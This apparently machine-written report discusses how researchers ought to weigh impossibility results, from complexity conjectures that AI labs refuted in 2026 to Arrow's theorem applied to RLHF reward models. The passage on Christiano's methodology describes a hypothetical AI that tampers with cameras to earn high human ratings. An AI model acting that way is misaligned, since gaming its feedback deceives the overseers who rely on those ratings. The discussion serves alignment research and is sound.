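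Fortnow's other example was vertex cover. Suppose a town wants a camera on at least one end of every street, using as few cameras as possible. A simple method is to pick any street that has no camera, put one at each end, and repeat. Any plan needs a camera on at least one end of each street picked, and no two of those streets share a junction, so the method uses at most twice as many cameras as necessary. The Unique Games Conjecture implied that it was NP-hard to guarantee any fixed factor below 2, such as 1.99 times the minimum.

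In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis and therefore SETH, so the argument about edit distance no longer works. The same month, it proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which made the result about cameras a theorem. The conjecture concerns equations of the form x − y = b, on a clock face with p hours instead of 12. Dana Moshkovitz explained in a talk summary in Aaronson's *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026) that, under the conjecture, finding a solution that satisfies 1 per cent of the equations is NP-hard for a large enough p, even if some solution satisfies 99 per cent. OpenAI also published direct proofs of the conjecture's main consequences, so those would hold even if the proof of the conjecture contained a mistake.

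Expert opinion before October had been a poor guide. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier about three hardness conjectures that he and many others believed. Besides the exponential time hypothesis, they were:

- 3SUM: deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero takes about n² steps.
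- APSP: finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps.

All three turned out to be false. An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for refuting 3SUM and APSP, a day before the Unique Games proof appeared. Aaronson writes that many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, but that she never did. Gasarch, who had believed all four conjectures, scored himself "1-for-4".

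He admits in his note that the evidence for 3SUM was mainly that many people had looked for a faster method and failed. He had a better reason to believe that P differs from NP: a fast algorithm for a single NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He wished there were a similar reason for 3SUM. The October results don't change the belief that P differs from NP. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, says that none of the results in OpenAI's release brings anyone closer to settling P versus NP.

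Some beliefs about limits have even less support. Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes limits that seemed plausible because the number was neat. A 1976 method for one version of the travelling salesman problem finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some people thought 1.5 was the best possible factor, until researchers improved on it in 2020 by 1 part in 10^36. Multiplying two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps also looked like a natural limit, until OpenAI beat it in October by a similarly tiny margin.

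Neat numbers are sometimes right, though. In October OpenAI showed how to multiply two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) in about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch thought 2.25 was neat enough to be optimal, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. Then in November, as he recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI proved that any method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Methods that work on the individual bits of the numbers might still be faster.

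The same week, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. So AI systems don't always refute the hardness conjectures they work on.

How much a refutation matters depends on what people used the conjecture for. The new algorithm for 3SUM takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a list of a million numbers, that is only about 1.1 per cent fewer than n², and the algorithm's overheads probably outweigh the saving. A programmer who had stopped looking for a much faster method has little reason to start again. Gasarch suggests replacing the conjecture with a weaker one, that no method takes fewer than about n^1.5 steps. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new 3-SAT algorithm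 will never beat the method that practical solvers already use.

The proofs that connected other problems to these conjectures are also still correct. Gasarch counts 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, meaning that a method clearly faster than n² for any of them gives one for all of them. Before October, the equivalence was a reason to think they were all hard, and now it provides a faster algorithm for each.

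A reader can estimate how much to believe a conditional result. Suppose the reader is 90 per cent sure of a conjecture and thinks one of its consequences has an even chance of being true if the conjecture is false. The consequence then has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95 per cent. If someone refutes the conjecture, the probability falls to 50 per cent. So it was reasonable to doubt these results a little before October and much more afterwards, but it was never reasonable to ignore them.

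### What a limit result is worth to someone making a choice

A result can be certain and still be worth little to someone if it would not change what they do. Suppose a research team must choose between two approaches to a problem. There is a 50 per cent chance that some unknown obstacle blocks approach A completely. If nothing blocks it, approach A succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Approach B succeeds 6 per cent of the time.

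Without more information, the team should choose A, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time overall. Now suppose a free and reliable test can show whether A is blocked. Half the time A isn't blocked, and the team has a 20 per cent chance of success with it. The other half of the time, the team switches to B and has a 6 per cent chance. The test raises the average chance of success to 13 per cent, a gain of three percentage points, even though learning that A is blocked doesn't show the team how to solve the problem.

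The gain depends on how good B is:

| B succeeds | Best choice without the test | With the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% (A) | 10% | 0 |
| 6% | 10% (A) | 13% | 3 points |
| 10% | 10% (either) | 15% | 5 points |
| 15% | 15% (B) | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| 20% | 20% (B) | 20% | 0 |

The test is most useful when A and B look equally good. If B always fails, the test can't raise the team's chance of success, because switching to B wouldn't help. If B succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time, the team should choose B whatever the test shows.

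B doesn't have to be a finished method, so this gives little support to people who ignore a limit result until someone offers an alternative. If the team has a 30 per cent chance of finding a new approach that would succeed 20 per cent of the time, looking for one also gives a 6 per cent chance of success. Someone who learns that A is blocked can nearly always spend the time on something valuable, even if it is a different problem.

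The test can also be valuable when B is worthless, if pursuing a blocked approach does harm. Suppose success is worth 100 points, and trying A when it is blocked does 30 points of damage, perhaps because people rely on a safety method that doesn't work. Without the test, trying A brings an average of 10 points of benefit and 15 of damage, so the team should do nothing. With the test, the team can avoid A when it is blocked and try it otherwise, for an average gain of 10 points.

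Real limit results are rarely as reliable as this test. In the earlier case where B succeeds 6 per cent of the time and failure does no damage, suppose a theorem shows that A is blocked, but only if its assumptions fit the team's situation. If they don't fit, the chance that A is blocked stays at 50 per cent. The team should switch to B once it is more than 70 per cent sure that A is blocked, because A's chance of success is then below 6 per cent. It reaches that point if the chance that the assumptions fit is above 40 per cent. So the team could think that the theorem probably doesn't apply and still be right to switch to B.

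### Good reasons and bad reasons

A researcher has good reason to give a theorem less weight if they can name an assumption they doubt and explain why it might fail in the case at hand, as Hermann did. The doubt also has to be large enough to affect their choice. How large depends on what else they could be doing. If the result is conditional on a conjecture, the conjecture is the assumption to examine.

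An even better reason to discount an impossibility result is that people claim more than the theorem proves, because a reader can often notice this without being able to judge the proof. The right response is to accept the theorem and reject the larger claim, as with *Perceptrons*, or with arguments that nobody can control AI because no program can check every other program.

People can also reasonably set a result aside if it would not change anything they do. For example, an engineer can ignore a proof that a method is impossible if they never planned to use that method. They should not conclude that the result is false or unimportant, because someone else may face a choice that depends on it.

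The lack of a constructive alternative is a bad reason to doubt a result, because it affects only how useful the result is, not whether it is true. Even the effect on usefulness is often smaller than people think. The failure of similar theorems is not a much better reason for doubt unless someone can say how this one might fail. Coleman and Mandula's critics, for example, would have needed to suggest a different algebra, or at least notice that the theorem depended on the choice of algebra.

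Bad writing is another poor reason to discount an impossibility result, though a tempting one. Moshkovitz at first thought OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from an AI. She studied it with colleagues and an AI model, and by the end of the month she was giving talks explaining how it worked.

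## How could alignment researchers judge limit results better?

Researchers have to decide how much time a limit result deserves before anyone knows what will come of it. This judgment is part of what they call research taste. Alignment researchers who mentor newcomers describe taste as intuitions about which problem to pick, which odd result to pursue, and when to give up. It develops slowly because researchers may need months to find out that a project was a bad choice. Mentors therefore suggest ways to get feedback sooner. For example, a student can list project ideas, guess how a mentor would rate each, and then ask about the biggest disagreements.

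Failure comes up often in this advice, but mostly as the student's own failure and a lesson for the next project. Much less of it covers how to weigh someone else's finding that an approach can't work. A mentor could adapt the guessing exercise to teach this by giving a student the Coleman–Mandula theorem without its sequel, asking which assumption looks weakest, and comparing the answer with what physicists eventually dropped. This is an inference from the general advice, not an established practice. The student would get feedback in an afternoon, but the famous theorems are often ones that somebody got round, so students might come to expect a way round every time.

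Limit results are central to the method Paul Christiano describes in *My research methodology*. He alternates between inventing an algorithm for training a safe AI and inventing a story in which that algorithm goes badly wrong. For example, an AI might predict the camera footage that each of its plans would produce, and choose the plan whose footage people would rate highest. The AI could get the highest ratings by tampering with the cameras. Christiano doesn't know if this would really happen, but one plausible story is enough to make him look for a better algorithm. If all his algorithms fail and he can't think of another, he tries to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. He counts such an account as a second "victory condition" for his work.

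He deliberately sets a low bar for failure stories. When Rohin Shah asked how he knew that a story was good enough, he replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". He does test his stories by adding detail. In one of them, an AI ran a detailed simulation of a world that included its own computer, which is impossible, but a version with a coarser simulation remained plausible. A low bar makes sense for someone who wants an algorithm that works in the worst case. But it also makes a failure story weak evidence about what an algorithm will do in practice, and other people could easily read too much into it.

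### What one funder asks for

The UK's AI Security Institute has explicitly asked for impossibility results. Its Alignment Project fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project*). One of the fund's calls, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, invites both guarantees and impossibility results about ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. Some of its questions accept either answer, as Abel recommended. For example, one proof about prover-estimator debate relies on an exponentially slow algorithm. The institute suspects that no faster algorithm would work, and asks researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. It also asks for cases where a weak checker provably can't guarantee the safety of a stronger system, as long as those cases correspond to problems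 people want solved in deployment.

Two other calls take the same view. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* invites impossibility results because they help researchers focus on what is tractable, and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists them alongside new algorithms. So at least one large funder does not insist on a constructive alternative. This isn't good evidence about the field as a whole, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The total also doesn't show how much money went to work on limits. The fund has closed to applications, and the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

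### Arrow's theorem and the training of language models

A limit on ordinary language model training shows what better judgement might involve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. If people disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences, which is close to Arrow's problem.

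Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF, along with a theorem of Amartya Sen's about individual rights. He concluded that no unique voting rule can align AI democratically, and that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, drew a more practical lesson. If a rule works only from rankings, it must give up Arrow's independence condition to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes, and many rules do this. They illustrate the choice with 23 people who rank three options:

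| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A method called ranked pairs ignores the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, so B wins.

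Standard reward training already favours one of these rules, the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that if it had data on every pair and could give each answer any score, it would rank the answers exactly as Borda does. A laboratory that uses RLHF has therefore given up Arrow's independence condition, perhaps without noticing, so Arrow's theorem doesn't show that RLHF is impossible.

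Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of B to the options, and everyone ranks it next to B, with 12 people preferring the original wording and 11 the paraphrase. Under the Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a person prefers it to a rival, B now has 36 points, C and the paraphrase have 35 each, and A has 32. B has overtaken C although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the way a laboratory samples answers could change its result.

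### List the assumptions and the ways round them

Anyone who publishes a limit result could list its assumptions and say what might become possible without each one. This proposal comes from the literature. It follows Dardashti's advice to read no-go theorems as lists of places to look, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) recommends turning every impossibility result into a rule for engineers. Here is such a list for the goal of combining many people's rankings into one ranking that meets Arrow's conditions:

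| Assumption | Relaxation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only rankings of A and B affect how society ranks A and B | Choose a rule openly, such as the Borda count | Near-copies or other added options can change the result |
| The rule sees nothing but rankings | Ask people for more comparisons, or how strongly they feel | More work for raters, and strengths are hard to compare |
| Everyone gets the same ranking | Use a lottery, several models or personalised ones | Less consistency, and people may hear only what they already believe |
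| People may have any combination of rankings | Check whether real rankings follow a simpler pattern | They may not, or may stop doing so on new questions |

Several researchers had noticed the assumption about information. Four years before Mishra's paper, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) pointed out that Arrow's constraints might not apply to AI systems, and *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) calls the restriction to rankings "often hidden". A little more information can help a lot. If each person compares only one pair of answers, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart.

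A lottery avoids having to pick one winner from a cycle. For the 23 people above, the "maximal lottery" would pick answer B seven times out of 11, A three times, and C, the winner under the Borda count, only once. On average, this lottery gets at least as many votes as any other answer or mixture of answers put up against it.

The last relaxation needs supporting data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies it to benchmarks, where the "voters" are different measures of an AI system's performance, and argues that it is unreasonable to assume these measures could rank the systems in any combination of ways. A laboratory could similarly check its raters by counting how often their majority preferences form cycles.

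On this basis, a laboratory would publish the rule its training approximates, as Mishra recommends. It would give less weight to near-copies, using a method described by Halpern and colleagues. For disputed questions, it could follow Conitzer and colleagues' proposal to have several people rank the same answers and combine their rankings by an explicit rule before they reach the reward model. With five people per question, the same budget would cover a fifth as many questions. The laboratory should probably try the newer methods on a small scale first, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the work on them as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

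The list takes authors time to write, and they may leave out the assumption that matters most, as Coleman and Mandula did. Authors must also be able to enter "none known" under relaxations. *The Deterministic Horizon* concedes that its principle would be weaker if engineers learned from some results only to avoid a problem entirely, but that would not count against those results.

### Name the project that should change

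Authors could also name a project that should stop or change if their result holds. This is an inference from the decision example in the last section, where information had no value if it couldn't affect what the team did. Arrow's theorem, for example, means that nobody should promise a neutral way of combining rankings, but it doesn't require any laboratory to give up RLHF.

In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved a more specific result, that a simple reward model can score one answer above another that everyone prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this can happen with an example much like this one. Suppose a reward model scores answers by two features, detail and accuracy, and has a limited total weight to divide between them. A rater's own score is accuracy plus a tenth of detail.

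| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Rater's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the model learns the opposite. Answer A differs greatly from the other two in detail, so the model reduces its training error most by putting nearly all its weight on detail. The tiny difference between B and C hardly affects the total error. With several raters, this can happen without an explicit limit on the weights, because disagreements among the raters can have the same effect.

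Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. Changing the data works better. Under suitable assumptions, a simple reward model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction evenly and the two answers in every pair are the same distance apart, though it can still go against majorities. A team planning a slightly more flexible reward model to fix the failure should therefore work on its choice of comparisons instead. The theorems don't cover the very large networks that companies train, so they give no reason to stop work on those.

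In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) took the data as given and asked how much a simple score must be corrected to respect unanimous and majority preferences. They gave each answer its own correction and looked for the smallest total correction that would achieve this. They also developed a method that penalises mistakes in the simple score, because a new answer has no correction. On a set of real preferences, this method broke 16 per cent fewer of the required rankings than standard training of the same kind of model. The gain is modest, but a laboratory can compare it with the cost of collecting better data.

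Naming a project has drawbacks too. Authors may misunderstand what someone else's project depends on, and the people who run it may take offence. Some important results have no project to name yet. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, could help. UK AISI sketches them to find gaps in current approaches, and an author could point to the step in a sketch that a limit result would undermine.

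### Check the step from theorem to claim

Reviewers usually check whether a proof is correct, but someone also needs to check the step from the theorem to a claim about AI. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a paper about explaining predictions, checks its own analogy with Arrow's theorem and concludes that what the two results share is "a one-line observation, not a theorem". The suggestion that such checks should be a routine part of reviewing is this report's inference.

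Mishra's paper has the kind of errors a critic could find. Arrow's theorem leaves no rule that is best by every standard, but many rules, including the Borda count, treat all raters equally. The paper's illustration of Sen's theorem is also wrong. Sen proved that if at least two people each have the final say over some private matter, a rule that accepts all preferences will sometimes have to override a unanimous preference. Mishra imagines three answers about a political party, which say that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. These rankings don't produce a conflict, because both raters agree only that 3 is better than 1, and choosing answer 2 is compatible with that and with the rights in the example.

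Changing the second rater's ranking to 1, 2, 3 restores the paradox. If the first rater decides between 1 and 3 and the second decides between 2 and 3, the first rules out answer 1 and the second rules out answer 3. That leaves answer 2, although both raters prefer answer 1 to it.

Sen's theorem therefore still holds, but the claim that universal alignment is impossible needs more support. A laboratory could let each user choose which answer they see. It would then have to ignore what users want other people to see, even when they all agree, which would mean giving up the unanimity condition. Many people would find that acceptable for a chatbot.

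The main drawback of this check is the time it takes the critic. The person who knows most about an affected project may also have a stake in it, so publishing the criticism with the author's reply would help.

### Credit saved time, and consider waiting

Researchers have already proposed giving negative results and refutations more room at machine learning conferences. Hiring and grant committees could also count the time such work saves, although this suggestion is our own inference. Suppose five researchers plan to spend a year on an approach, and a preliminary check has a one in five chance of showing that it can't work. On average, the check would free one researcher-year for other work, so it is worth doing if it takes much less time than that. The saving is hard to measure afterwards because the team might have stopped anyway. People might also claim credit for ending projects that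 would have succeeded, so committees should ask for evidence that the result justified the decision to stop.

Laboratories should also count delaying a system, or not deploying it at all, among their options. Otherwise a limit result that offers no alternative method will seem to leave them with nothing to do. Christiano's method leaves these options out because he rejects any algorithm that is unsafe or uncompetitive. That restriction is sensible for his search, but a company deciding what to release doesn't have to adopt it.

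The idea has some support in the literature. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses an impossibility theorem to limit how autonomous a system may be if an organisation must be able to hold people accountable in the traditional way. Extending this to limit results in general is an inference. For RLHF, Conitzer and colleagues mention that the US government might want one AI system that affects all its citizens. If nobody can agree on how to combine the citizens' preferences, the government could wait, or use the system only for tasks on which people mostly agree.

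Waiting deprives people of the system's benefits, and a less careful competitor may go ahead. Waiting also doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem, which applies equally to officials who combine people's rankings without a computer. Delay is therefore easier to justify if the time will be used, for example to collect better data or hold a public debate about the rule.

### Objections

One objection to giving limit results more attention is that anyone can write down a few attractive conditions, prove that they conflict and announce that alignment is impossible. The changes above would make such claims harder to make, because authors would have to say which assumptions they use and what should change as a result. They would also let busy readers set many papers aside quickly, but readers might set aside the wrong ones. In 1951 Arrow might have struggled to name a project that should stop, so readers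 who applied these requirements strictly could have dismissed his theorem.

Limit results might also discourage newcomers, a fear that Yampolskiy reported. It is hard to know how often this happens, because people rarely write about why they left a field. Arrow's theorem seems to have attracted researchers, and Trodden thinks no-go theorems do the same in physics. Teachers could help by presenting a limit result with any possible relaxations. If there are none, it is still better for students to learn that before they start a doctorate.

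The most serious objection is that a field may abandon an approach too soon, as happened with perceptrons. A laboratory can reduce this risk by recording why it stopped working on an approach and what would make it start again. For example, a laboratory that had stopped because of a result that depended on the exponential time hypothesis would have known from its record to look again in October 2026. Someone has to keep such records up to date, and they won't help if the mistake is in an assumption that nobody wrote down, so it may be worth letting one or two people continue with an approach that everyone else has dropped.

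### When AI can prove the theorems

AI systems can now prove hard theorems, which makes some of this work much easier. A researcher can ask a model to drop each assumption in turn and check whether the conclusion still holds. Computers can also catch more errors in proofs. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, and they say the value can be corrected. A formal check would have caught it earlier. AI is already helping to interpret results too. Halpern and colleagues disclose that AI models helped with the conceptual development and writing of their survey.

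But making proofs easier to produce will also lead to more impossibility theorems, including many about conditions that nobody cares about. Researchers will probably spend less time asking whether a theorem is true and more asking whether it matters to their work. Their judgment of what matters may improve more slowly than the supply of theorems grows, because a model can settle a mathematical question in hours, while it may take years to learn whether dropping a project was wise.

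Models can help researchers judge whether a limit result is relevant, but they need facts that a proof doesn't contain. For RLHF, these include how often the raters' majority preferences form cycles, how many of the answers are near-copies, and how often the reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. The companies that collect the comparisons are in the best position to measure these. If they published the figures, outside researchers could judge which of the theorems apply. Publishing them would take some work to protect the raters' privacy, and might embarrass the companies.
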